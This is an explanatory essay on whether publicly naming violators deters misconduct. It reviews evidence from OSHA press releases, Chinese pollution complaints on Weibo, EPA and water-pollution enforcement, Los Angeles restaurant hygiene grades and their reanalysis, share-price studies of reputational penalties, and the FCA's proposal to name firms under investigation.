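About 70% of the releases got coverage, with an average of 2.2 articles each. When OSHA fined a metal recycler in Lubbock, Texas, $64,400, the local newspaper listed the hazards much as the release had and explained what OSHA means by a "serious" violation. It also printed the company's complaint that OSHA "may prefer to try its case in the media". A worker at another plant could learn a lot from such a story without visiting OSHA's website. But editors choose what to print, and they may choose cases that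 people would have talked about anyway. The split between covered and uncovered releases is therefore good evidence that news coverage matters, but not that it accounts for the whole gap.

Johnson found that peers improved only where unions were strong, and took this as a sign that employers feared costly demands from their workers. Heese and Leonelli's result on unions suggests another possible reason, that unionized workers fear retaliation less and so are more willing to call OSHA. Employers in those places may have worried about inspections as well as wages and resignations.

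### When one story fades

Attention to OSHA's press releases can fade in three ways. A story can drop out of the news, which limits how long one release works. Employers and reporters can get used to OSHA naming violators, so later releases have less effect. And the newspapers that carry the stories can shrink or close, so even a first release may reach hardly anyone.

Heese and Leonelli tested how long the effect of one story lasts by tracking workers' tips for two years. They kept only counties with a single release in that time, 172 of the 554, to avoid picking up the effects of later releases. Johnson split his three-year window into periods. The table shows both sets of results. The violation figures come from the *Online Appendix* to Johnson's 2020 article. They give the effect of a fine above the cutoff, compared with an average of 2.3 violations per inspection.

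| Months afterwards | Change in tips | Change in violations at peers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | +20% (months 1–3), +25% (months 4–6) | −0.42 |
| 6 to 12 | −4% (months 7–9), +15% (months 10–12) | −0.70 |
| 12 to 24 | +8% | −0.37 |
| 24 to 36 | not measured | −0.50 |

Heese and Leonelli conclude that the rise in tips disappears after about six months. None of the later estimates is statistically significant, but they are imprecise because there were so few releases. The estimate for months 10 to 12 is as large as the study's main result, and the data for the second year are compatible with anything from a 5% fall to a 23% rise. The effect probably weakens after six months, but the evidence that it disappears is weak.

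The size of the drop in violations shows no visible trend over time. In the 2017 draft, Johnson reported clear effects in all four periods, with the largest in the third year. The published estimates follow a similar pattern but are noisier, each with a standard error of about 0.25, so only the drop in months 6 to 12 is clearly different from zero. Johnson's study window ended at 36 months, and nobody seems to have measured the effect beyond that.

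A news story can bring a brief rise in tips and a long improvement in compliance, because repairs last after the tips stop. Suppose a plant has ten hazards when the story appears. In the next few months a worker reports one, and the manager, worried about being next, fixes five. A year later nobody at the plant remembers the story or calls OSHA, partly because there is less to report. An inspector who arrives in the thirtieth month still finds about half as many violations as before.

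The two effects also involve different people. A worker may need a recent story to prompt a call to OSHA, while a manager who has learned that OSHA publicizes large fines doesn't forget it when coverage stops. Some precautions, such as training and maintenance, have to be paid for every year, so they continue only if the manager's belief lasts. Johnson's figures suggest that it lasts at least three years, but he could not separate lasting beliefs from lasting repairs.

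### When naming becomes routine

In the 2014 draft, Johnson wrote that the effects on peers "dissipate over time the longer an active press release policy has been in place". His evidence was a comparison between regions rather than a trend over time. In New England and the Southeast, which adopted the cutoff early, he found no detectable effect on peers after 2009.

He labelled this part of the draft "very preliminary", with good reason. It covered only about three years of inspections, and it compared areas by whether a fine had passed the cutoff, not by whether OSHA had issued a release. He was also still working out which offices had adopted the cutoff early. The 2013 draft lists New England and a region in the South, the 2014 draft adds the Southeast, and the 2017 draft lists only New England and the Southeast. Unions are weak in much of the Southeast, which could explain a small effect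 there even if press releases had not lost their novelty.

Johnson does not repeat the claim in the 2017 draft or in the abstract of the 2020 article, and the published appendix contains no test of a policy's age.

Naming could still have worked in New England and the Southeast for several years, as the figures for 2002 to 2007 suggest, and then worn off. Workers' tips are some evidence against this. When Heese and Leonelli dropped releases from before 2009, the rise in tips was 19%, slightly more than the 15% in the full sample, so later releases seem to have prompted workers at least as well as earlier ones. But this is only weak evidence about managers, who are the ones who would grow used to the threat.

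OSHA may not have named firms often enough for people to lose interest. Heese and Leonelli found 4,310 releases over almost 20 years, or about 220 a year for a large part of the country. A better test would compare the effects of the first, fifth and twentieth releases in an area, but few areas have had that many.

### When the newspaper closes

Johnson had no direct measure of how healthy local papers were, so he looked at what kind of newspaper dominated the area around each named firm. Small local papers are more likely than large ones to print an OSHA release. Among peers 5 to 50 km away, a release reduced violations by 1.29, or 50%, where the dominant paper served few zip codes, and by 0.42, or 20%, where it served many. When he split areas by the paper's national circulation instead, the falls were 47% and 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. His 2022 slides describe the effect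 as larger in areas with "robust local newspapers", though more exactly it was larger where the main paper was small and local.

Local newspapers have been disappearing, and their circulation in the United States fell by nearly 50% in two decades, according to a 2021 summary of *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The full study, by Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, examined what companies did after a local newspaper closed.

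Pérez-Cavazos and his co-authors used Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from 44 federal agencies that covers pollution, fraud and labour law as well as workplace safety. Their sample had 26,450 violations at 10,647 facilities of 1,383 listed companies between 2000 and 2017. Newspapers closed at different times between 2003 and 2015, so the researchers could compare the change at facilities that lost a paper with the change at facilities elsewhere, including other sites of the same company. Over the three years after a closure, the number of violations rose by 1.1% and the penalties by 15.2%. They take the larger rise in penalties as a sign that the misconduct became more serious.

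Three findings make it less likely that local economic decline caused both the newspaper closures and the rise in misconduct. First, the rise was concentrated in counties that had only one local paper. Second, it was concentrated in companies that were large or often in the news, even though less prominent companies in the same county faced the same local economy. Third, misconduct also rose after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Craigslist made closures more likely but gave factories no obvious reason to break the law.

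The 1.1% probably understates the change, because the data include only violations that an agency detected. If news stories prompt tips, as Heese and Leonelli found, then regulators will also get fewer leads from a town without a newspaper. This problem affects pollution data less, since companies must report toxic emissions even when they are legal. In an interview with Good Jobs First, the group that runs Violation Tracker, one of the researchers said that these emissions rose by almost 20% after a newspaper closed.

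Newspapers also investigate companies on their own and report on lawsuits and layoffs, so the closure study measures the effect of losing all of that scrutiny, not just coverage of OSHA's press releases. It also covers only listed companies, while many of the employers that OSHA fines are small builders and workshops.

Shrinking news coverage could make the releases less effective, and a rough calculation suggests by how much. With 70% of releases in the news, if tips rise 20% for those and 1% for the rest, the average rise is about 14%, close to the main estimate. If only 35% got coverage, the average rise would be about 8%, assuming the lost stories were as effective as the ones that remain.

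Johnson has suggested that social media could do some of this work, because workers at companies such as Starbucks and Google already use it to publicize bad practices. OSHA itself joined Twitter in September 2016 and had posted about 4,500 times by July 2024, but fewer than 6% of the posts were about enforcement. OSHA tweeted about only 12 of the inspections in Heese and Leonelli's sample.

### OSHA's releases since 2017

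Even if attention doesn't fade, OSHA can stop publicizing violations. It issued no press releases between 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump took office, and 23 February. The first new one praised the renewal of a safety partnership with a construction trade group in Ohio. OSHA issued nine more in March. The construction magazine ENR reported in *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers* that the new approach seemed to stress cooperation over enforcement.

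OSHA continued to name employers after the 2009 policy ended. Heese and Leonelli's sample includes releases from after June 2019, but they account for less than 5% of the observations, while that period makes up 18% of the years covered. The pandemic disrupted inspections in those years, and the study's matching rules excluded many releases, so the low share is only weak evidence that OSHA was publicizing fewer cases near the old cutoff.

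OSHA still names employers under the second Trump administration. Its *News Releases* for February 2026 include one about violations at Horizon Biofuels after a deadly explosion. Those for July and August include proposed fines of $496,000 for a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer and more than $700,000 for a pulp mill in Maine. These cases are far above the old $40,000 cutoff. OSHA may now use a higher cutoff, or officials may choose case by case. Either would leave out the mid-level violators whose releases Johnson studied.

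No study appears to have measured what the 2017 change did to workplace safety. Such a study would be hard to do well because the change affected the whole country at once and came with other changes in enforcement. If the effect of a release lasts three years, the last ones issued under the old policy would also have had an effect until about the start of 2020, just before the pandemic.

OSHA is also doing less of the enforcement that produces the releases. Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026) reported that, according to six Democratic senators, OSHA carried out 20% fewer inspections in 2025 and issued 42% fewer fines for severe violations. Fewer large fines leave OSHA with fewer cases to publicize. Fewer inspections also weaken the threat of publicity, because OSHA can name only the employers it catches. In the earlier example,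 publicity raised the expected cost of a violation to $2,400 a year, enough to make the factory install a $2,000 guard. If the chance of being caught falls by a fifth, that cost falls to $1,920, and the factory leaves the machine unguarded.

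## Polluters and restaurants: other tests of public disclosure

Johnson's estimates depend on about 75 press releases from one agency, OSHA. Economists have also tested publicity on factories in China and the United States and on restaurants in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles study became the most famous in the field but has held up the worst.

### A social media experiment on Chinese polluters

China's environment ministry makes the country's largest industrial polluters run sensors that record their emissions every hour. In 2020 the network covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75% of industrial emissions. Since 2013 local governments have had to publish the readings in real time, next to the legal limits, so anyone can spot a violation on the day it happens. More than a third of the plants still broke a limit in 2019.

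Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, used this network for a trial from May to December 2020, randomly assigning each plant to one of three groups. When a plant in the control group (about a seventh of the total) broke a limit, they did nothing. When a plant in the private group (five-sevenths) broke one, a volunteer complained privately, either to the local regulator by direct message, website or hotline, or to the plant by phone. When a plant in the public group (the remaining seventh) broke one, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator's official account. The private and public complaints had essentially the same wording.

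Twelve graduate students, who did not know which group a plant was in, first checked each apparent violation and threw out false alarms, such as readings from plants that had stopped production. Of the 12,596 they checked, 5,366 were real, and the volunteers filed 2,941 complaints.

On an average day, about 94 in every 10,000 control plants were breaking a limit. Private complaints cut this rate by 24%, to about 71, and public posts cut it by 62%, to about 36. Public posts also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in plants' emissions by 12.2% and of organic pollution in their waste water by 3.7%. Private complaints had no statistically significant effect on either. The effect of public posts grew over the first months, then levelled off and showed no sign of fading before the experiment ended.

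Almost all of the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment. Specific deterrence would produce this pattern, since a plant received a complaint only after a violation. The improvement was also cheap. When the researchers went along on inspections, they saw that nearly all large plants already owned the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save energy. After a post, plants' pollution tended to drop below 40% of the limit instead of staying just under it, which suggests that they had turned the equipment back on. Firms that would have to redesign a product or retrain their staff might respond much less.

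Hardly anyone saw the posts. Ordinary ones received an average of 0.66 likes and shares, so the plants can't have been reacting to public outrage. Buntaine and his co-authors think the regulator was the audience that mattered. Local officials told them that politicians wanted lax enforcement for important employers, but that a protest over pollution could end a career, and a public post looked like an early sign of a protest.

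To test this, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the posts. Regulators then replied about 40% more often (the usual rate was 15.5%), wrote replies twice as long, and were over 60% more likely to document an inspection of the plant. Buntaine and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that public posts "appear to tilt regulators' focus" from economic growth towards avoiding unrest. Plants that made consumer goods, which have the most to lose with shoppers, responded no more consistently than others. In the compliance formula, the posts seem to have raised p and F, the chance and size of a penalty, but not R.

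A private phone call to the plant worked about as well as a private complaint to the regulator, which fits this account less well. Some managers may have cleaned up simply because they learned that a stranger was watching their readings.

### Did the pollution move elsewhere?

A regulator with a fixed number of inspectors might visit the plants that people complain about and neglect the rest. To test for this, the researchers varied the share of plants assigned to the complaint groups, which was 95% in 60% of cities and 70% in the others. If complaints only shifted inspectors' attention, the control plants should have polluted more in the cities with more complaints.

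Control plants broke limits about equally often in cities with more complaints and cities with fewer, while plants in the complaint groups broke them 20% less often where complaints were more common. Sulphur dioxide in the outside air was also 3.5% lower in the cities with more complaints. Both differences are only weakly significant. The sulphur dioxide readings came from monitoring stations that the factories do not control, so they are some evidence that plants had not simply tampered with their own sensors.

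Every city had some complaints, so this test compares many complaints with slightly fewer. If the groups were spread evenly, about 16% of plants were exposed to public posts in one kind of city and about 12% in the other. That comparison is enough to judge a large shift of pollution to other plants unlikely, but it is a poor test of whether the first few posts in a city make its other plants more careful, as Johnson found OSHA's press releases did.

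Buntaine and his co-authors calculate that posting about every violation would prevent 51,000 violations a year. The labour would cost about 170,000 yuan, and the benefit would be at least 360 million yuan at the rates China charges for pollution. But the experiment involved at most a few hundred public posts. If officials respond because a post is a sign of unusual anger, they may respond less when every violation gets one, and eight months of data from one country aren't enough to tell whether they would.

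### The watch list that became public

The Chinese posts combined publicity with pressure on the regulator. A list kept by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets researchers study regulatory attention and publicity separately. The EPA compiled it every month to track plants under the Clean Air Act, the main federal air pollution law, and meant it only for its own staff. From late 2011 the public learned that the list existed and which plants were on some monthly versions.

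Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, estimated that initial listing reduced a plant's chance of a violation by 10 to 15 percentage points, and that the public release of the list reduced it by 15 to 23 points.

Neighbours and customers could not react to a list they didn't know about, so the effect of listing presumably came from closer attention by regulators. The effect of publication is harder to interpret because state agencies do most of the inspecting and fining under US environmental law, and the EPA rarely uses its formal powers against states that neglect the job. Evans and Stafford (2019), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement efforts*, examined whether the list gave the EPA an informal way to influence those states. A state official whose worst plants had just appeared on a public list had a reason to act, much like a Chinese official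 tagged on Weibo. Some of the 15 to 23 points may therefore come from tougher enforcement rather than the plants' fear for their reputations.

The estimate for listing also has a problem that the Chinese experiment avoided. An agency that tracks troubled plants tends to list them when their records are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. This is less of a problem for the publication estimate, because the plants were already on the list when the names came out, but that estimate is more likely to pick up the effects of anything else that happened to listed plants at about the same time. Both estimates cover only listed plants, so they measure specific deterrence and don't show whether other plants responded. The EPA has since dropped the list.

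### One fine, many plants

The best evidence on how sanctioning one polluter affects other plants comes from fines. Shimshack and Ward, in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, estimated that one additional fine for water pollution cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant.

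About 98% of pulp and paper plants met their limits in an average month. A state with 20 mills, each breaking its limit in 2% of months, would have about five violations a year, and fewer than two after one mill was fined. A researcher who looked only at the fined mill would see its violations fall from about 0.24 a year to 0.08, and would miss the 95% of the reduction that occurred at the other 19 mills.

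Shimshack and Ward attribute the other mills' improvement after a fine to the regulator's reputation. Sanctions without a fine had no such effect, so managers seem to take notice of a competitor's sanction only when it includes a fine. A drop in customers' or neighbours' opinion of the fined mill would not explain why the other mills improved.

Johnson's results are compatible with this. He found that fines of just over $40,000 had no more effect on other firms than slightly smaller fines did, unless OSHA also publicised them, whereas Shimshack and Ward estimated the effect of an additional fine. The industries also differ in size. News of a fine can spread among a few dozen mills without a press release, but a builder in a large city may never hear that OSHA has fined another builder there.

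The main weakness, as with the watch list, is that regulators tend to act after a bad spell. A state that starts fining may also be getting tougher in other ways. Either could make the fine's effect look larger than it was.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

On three consecutive evenings in November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to have restaurants display a grade in the window, which was a disclosure rule rather than a publicity sanction. From 16 January 1998, each restaurant received a card at its next inspection, showing an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Cities within the county could choose whether to make the display compulsory, and most did so within a year.

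In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that requiring restaurants to display hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or about 5%. The requirement also made customers care about hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its score did. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

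Higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, though. After the cards were introduced, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought that inspectors were overlooking a violation or two to keep a restaurant from getting a B. For a measure that inspectors could not influence, they used hospital admissions for illnesses that people nearly always catch from food. In 1998 these fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using their full model, they estimated that compulsory display reduced these admissions by about 20%.

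Legislators found this persuasive. Nearly 30 places, including New York City, Seattle and South Korea, introduced restaurant grades after the study appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that someone cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates they could identify.

### What went wrong

Daniel Ho and his co-authors did not dispute the finding at first. They were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, with hospital admissions as the outcome, but found that admissions varied too much for the trial to detect even a 20% effect. To see why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the admissions data from five years to 26 and also collected data on laboratory-confirmed cases of illness.

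The longer record showed that Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked around 1994. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers tightened their safety practices, and cases fell for years afterwards. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they saw the decline but not the peak. They also compared Los Angeles with the whole of California, including the north, which had largely escaped the outbreak.

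Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, makes a better comparison. The figures are salmonella cases per 100,000 people:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and his co-authors then ran a placebo test. They applied the original model to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. A simplified version of the model gave the same 27% fall in admissions from 1999 for Los Angeles and for the counties that had changed nothing.

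The model had a second fault. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers and appendicitis, as an additional comparison, because restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect them. Done fully, this is a *triple difference*:

effect = (change in food-related admissions in LA − the same change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in LA − the same change elsewhere)

With the rest of Southern California as "elsewhere", and with changes in logarithms, where −0.19 means a fall of about 17%, the figures are:

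| | Food-related | Other digestive |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Rest of Southern California | −0.19 | +0.09 |

The effect is (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01, or almost zero. But the original model left out a term, which forced food-related and other digestive admissions outside Los Angeles to follow a single trend. That trend would be the average of −0.19 and +0.09, or −0.05. The calculation then becomes (−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05) = −0.27, an apparent fall of 24%.

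The −0.05 appears in both brackets and cancels out, so the model returns the gap between food-related and other digestive admissions within Los Angeles, whatever happened in the other counties. Handan-Nader and Ho confirm this in a later table, where fitting the model to Los Angeles alone gives the same estimates as fitting it to the whole state. Food poisoning was falling and other digestive illness was rising almost everywhere in Southern California, so the model would have found an effect almost anywhere in the region.

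Adding the missing term reduces the estimated fall from 27% to 18% when the comparison is still the whole of California. Changing the comparison to Southern California removes the remaining 18%.

### The reply and what remains

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too.

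If so, this would be general deterrence on a very large scale, but the timing does not fit. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, point out that the county had over 20,000 restaurants and inspected each only once or twice a year. Any effect of the cards should therefore have built up gradually in Los Angeles and reached other counties later. Instead, admissions fell at the same time and by about the same amount across ten counties, in a decline that had begun in 1994. They also quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that results with the missing term are "more trustworthy".

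The grades may still have prevented some illness. With Southern California as the comparison, the corrected estimate for compulsory display is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. In an earlier abstract, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the corrected designs could miss a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. Diners probably did pay attention to the cards, and restaurants probably did want an A, but the effect on health is unknown.

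Food Safety Magazine reported a survey in which health agencies that graded restaurants had 61% fewer outbreaks, on average, than agencies that did not. The agencies chose whether to grade and may have differed in other ways, so the survey is weak evidence that grading prevents outbreaks.

### Why the pollution results are stronger

The studies differ most obviously in what they measured. The Chinese sensors recorded the pollution that the posts complained about, every hour, at every plant. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 food-related hospital admissions a year, so a single batch of infected eggs, which restaurants couldn't keep out of the county, could swamp the effect of anything they did. Inspection scores reflected restaurants' conduct more directly, but the inspectors who set them knew that an A was worth money. OSHA's accident data have a similar weakness.

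The people who received the information also had different powers. A Chinese regulator could inspect a plant, order repairs and eventually fine it or shut it down, while a diner could only eat somewhere else. In Los Angeles, the cards added pressure from customers but did not expand inspectors' power to close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row. Customers saw only a letter, so a restaurant with a 90 had little to gain from reaching 95. The revenue figures show that customer pressure was real, but it was less closely tied to any particular hazard than an official's demand to fix one.

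But the pollution results are not equally secure. Only the Chinese study assigned publicity at random. Nobody re-examined the restaurant finding for about 15 years, though a check with just two more years of data would have cast doubt on it. The studies of the watch list and of fines also rely on comparisons over time, so a shock that the researchers did not know about could have skewed their results.

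The evidence that publicity works is also much better for the firms named than for their peers. The Chinese experiment and the watch list both suggest that publicity makes a violator clean up, at least when a regulator can follow through. Only Shimshack and Ward found a large effect on other polluters, and they studied fines, not publicity. One possible reason is that a complaint about a factory concerns only that factory, whereas a fine is evidence of how the regulator will treat other factories too.

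## Financial firms: reputational losses and the dispute over early naming

Counting violations shows whether a firm behaves better after a regulator names it, but not how much the bad publicity cost the firm. For companies with traded shares, economists can estimate that cost from the share price. This directly measures the reputational penalty, which the factory example assumed to be $200,000.

### From a share price to a reputational penalty

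An *event study* compares a company's share return around an announcement with the return that investors would otherwise have expected. Most shares move with the market, so the researcher first estimates how closely this company's shares usually follow it. The abnormal return is

AR = r − (α + βm)

Here r is the return on the company's shares and m is the return on the whole market. The constants α and β come from the company's record over roughly the previous year.

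Suppose a bank is worth £10 billion, and a regulator fines it £15 million and orders it to pay customers £25 million in compensation. From the day before the announcement to the day after, the bank's shares fall by 2.6% and the market falls by 0.5%. If β is 1.2 and α is close to zero, the expected fall in the bank's shares is 1.2 × 0.5% = 0.6%. The abnormal return is −2%, a loss of £200 million. Subtracting the fine and the compensation leaves 200 − 15 − 25 = £160 million, which economists treat as the reputational penalty. They reason that investors expect customers and lenders to demand better terms from a bank they trust less.

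A single figure like this means little, because a bank's shares can move by 2% for unrelated reasons, so researchers average over many announcements. Each announcement must also be news to investors, or the price will already have fallen. The remainder may overstate the loss of reputation, because it includes any other costs investors expect from the case, such as new compliance staff.

### British fines between 2001 and 2011

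Britain in the 2000s provides unusually clean data on reputational losses. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the main financial regulator until 2013, normally published nothing about a case until it had decided the penalty, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. The London Stock Exchange did the same for companies on its junior market, AIM. In the United States, by contrast, news of an investigation, a settlement and the lawsuits that follow can come out over several years.

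Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, began with all 341 British cases from January 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 of those because the news had come out early, and 15 more because the compensation was unknown, the company had changed owners or it had released other news at the same time, which left 40 cases. The table gives the averages as a percentage of the company's market value.

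| Cases | Abnormal return over three days | Fine | Compensation | Return after subtracting both payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |
| Harm to customers or investors (26) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Harm to others (14) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.43 |

The average reputational penalty is 1.41% of market value, about nine times the fine and about five times the fine and compensation combined. However, the article's conclusion also gives nine as the ratio to the fine and compensation combined.

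The average is imprecise. Its t-statistic of 1.65 implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 3% to a slight gain, though a test less sensitive to extreme cases gives clearer evidence of a loss. Adding back most of the excluded cases, for a sample of 80, reduced the average fall in share prices from 1.68% to 0.92%. Some reduction is unsurprising because leaks and other news blur the timing in those cases, but the true multiple could be well below nine.

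Armour and colleagues also checked whether investors were only pricing in the loss of profits from a banned practice. They compared misconduct that clearly made money, such as selling unsuitable products, with lapses that did not, such as poor protection of customers' data. The reputational penalty was about the same for both.

The most important result is that investors reacted strongly when a firm had harmed its own customers but, on average, not at all when it had harmed third parties, even though the fines for harming third parties were slightly larger. Abbey Life, a Lloyds subsidiary, is an example of the first kind of case. In 2002 the FSA fined it £1 million for mis-selling mortgage endowment policies, and it paid its customers £140 million in compensation. Deutsche Bank is an example of the second. In 2006 the FSA fined it £6.4 million over trading in the shares of the truck maker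 Scania that had moved the price, and most of the people harmed had no dealings with the bank over the trades.

However, half of the 14 cases with outside victims were failures to report transactions properly. Investors may have ignored these failures because they were technical, so the British data provide little evidence about companies that do serious damage to outsiders.

### Polluters and their neighbours

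Pollution is a better test, because it can seriously harm people who never buy from the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that American companies lost significant market value after an environmental violation, but only about as much as the legal penalties. The loss was larger when the legal penalty was larger. For example, if a chemical company loses $40 million in market value and its fines, damages and clean-up costs come to $38 million, only $2 million of the loss could be due to reputation.

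The study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. It measured returns over two days around the first press report, when investors still had to guess the eventual penalty, and the researchers knew the fines for only 148 cases. These data are messier than the British data, but Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) reproduced the result in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and then repeated the analysis with newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the reputational penalty was again indistinguishable from zero. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the replication was not fully independent.

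The British and American studies suggest that companies lose much more in the market when they harm the people who trade with them than when they harm anyone else. Cheated customers, and others who hear about it, can leave or ask for a lower price. A family living downwind of a refinery usually can't respond this way because it has no contract with the company. One exception is BP, whose sales fell after its 2010 oil spill although few of its customers lived on the Gulf coast.

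The same distinction helps explain the earlier findings. Workers trade with their employer, and OSHA's press releases had their largest effect where unions gave workers bargaining power. People living near Chinese factories do not trade with them, and publicity there seems to have worked by pushing the regulator to act.

In their VoxEU column, Armour and his co-authors conclude that fines should be much larger when misconduct harms outsiders, because the market adds no penalty of its own in those cases. This approach relies heavily on fines, which may be erratic. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of the variation in how much American polluters paid.

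Share prices do not capture some effects of publicity, such as the loss of prestige that executives described to Fisse and Braithwaite. Event studies also measure only the named firm's losses. Researchers know less about how a sanction affects other financial firms, according to *Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector*.

### The FCA's plan to name firms earlier

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over the FSA's supervision of firms' conduct in 2013, regulates about 42,000 firms and opens formal investigations into 10 to 12 of them a year. Under a policy dating from 2001, it announced an investigation before it ended only in "exceptional circumstances", which happened about once or twice a year. In February 2024, the FCA's consultation paper *Our Enforcement Guide and publicising enforcement investigations* (2024) proposed naming firms much earlier.

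The FCA would have used a public-interest test to decide whether to announce each investigation. It would have favoured an announcement that was likely to protect customers, bring in witnesses, answer public concern, show that the FCA was acting or deter other firms. It would have held back if an announcement might damage an investigation, harm consumers or threaten financial stability. It left harm to the named firm out of the test because it wanted to focus on its own legal objectives. The firm would normally have had no more than one business day's notice. About two-thirds of the investigations then open might have met the test, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

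The FCA's best example was the British Steel Pension Scheme. In 2018 it began investigating several firms that had advised steelworkers to transfer out of the scheme, and it later found that 46% of those who left had received unsuitable advice. Steelworkers repeatedly asked the FCA whether they could trust their advisers. The FCA said publicly that it was investigating many firms but did not name them, because investigations into poor advice were too common to count as exceptional. In 2022 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee told the FCA to consider publishing lists of such firms.

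The FCA's other main argument was that enforcement deters more when it follows soon after the misconduct. Investigations that closed in 2023/24 had taken an average of 42 months. In a submission to a House of Lords committee, the FCA (2024) said that more openness would "amplify the deterrent impact" of its work. That is plausible, but the studies of OSHA and of polluters tested publicity after an inspector had found a violation, a sensor had recorded one or a regulator had listed a plant. They do not show what happens when a regulator names a firm it has only begun to investigate.

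### Naming the wrong firm

The financial industry mainly objected that the FCA would name innocent firms. Of the FCA's past cases, 65% had ended without action. A House of Lords committee put the figure at 56%, and its chairman, Lord Forsyth, said that half of the firms investigated could have their reputations "unnecessarily and unfairly damaged", according to the UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025).

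That overstates the number of firms at risk, because the FCA did not plan to name every firm it investigated. By the time the Lords committee reported, the FCA had revised the plan in *Greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2024), and expected at most to double its one or two named announcements a year. If 56% to 65% of the extra cases ended without action, the plan would wrongly expose about one more regulated firm a year. Even this estimate assumes that every firm that escaped action was innocent, but some cases may have closed for lack of evidence.

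The FCA offered two safeguards. It would say in each announcement that it had reached no conclusion, and it would announce when it dropped a publicised case. TheCityUK (2025), which represents the financial industry, replied that in its experience such a disclaimer would not protect the firm. The event studies give this some support, since investors sell without waiting for certainty. A notice that a case has closed also cannot bring back customers who left two years earlier.

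The FCA also argued that its record was improving because it now opened fewer and better-chosen investigations. By June 2025, none of the investigations into regulated firms that it had opened since April 2023 had closed without action. This is weak evidence, because all of those cases were less than 27 months old, while the FCA's investigations had recently averaged 42 months, and the doubtful cases may take longer to close.

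### A penalty that nobody sets

A court or regulator can match a fine to the offence, but nobody sets the size of the loss from publicity. The British event study strengthens this objection, since it found that reputational losses were unrelated to the size of the fine, were larger relative to market value for smaller companies, and did not occur when the victims were outsiders. Firms told the FCA that reputational damage could destroy a small business and that frightened customers might act against their own interests, for example by paying charges to leave a product early.

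The FCA answered with share-price evidence, but its method was too crude to settle the question. Firms had cited share-price falls of 7% at Partnership Assurance in 2013, 14% at Quindell's parent in 2015 and 5% at Countrywide Assured's parent in 2016, all after an investigation became public. The FCA pointed out that it had announced related investigations into four other firms on the same day as Countrywide's, and that three of their share prices rose while the fourth fell by less than 1%. It also listed six companies it sanctioned in 2024 whose investigations were already public. Shares in three had fallen on the day the news came out, and shares in the other three had risen.

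These price changes are not adjusted for the market or for other news. Barclays, one of the six, rose by 8.72% on the day, almost certainly not because of the investigation. The six companies rose by an average of 0.7%, but the five others fell by an average of 0.9%. In the British event study, abnormal returns on a single day varied by about three percentage points from firm to firm, so an average loss of 1% or 2% could easily go undetected in a handful of cases. The FCA's figures do show that large falls are not inevitable.

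The FCA also argued that early naming would change less than firms feared, because 23 of its 41 open investigations into regulated or listed firms were already public, 15 of them disclosed by the firms themselves. But the law firm Linklaters pointed out that companies usually disclose an investigation towards the end, when they have a fair idea of the outcome. If the FCA announced it in the first few months, investors and customers would have to guess the outcome, and might expect a worse one than the firm eventually faced.

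### No way to appeal

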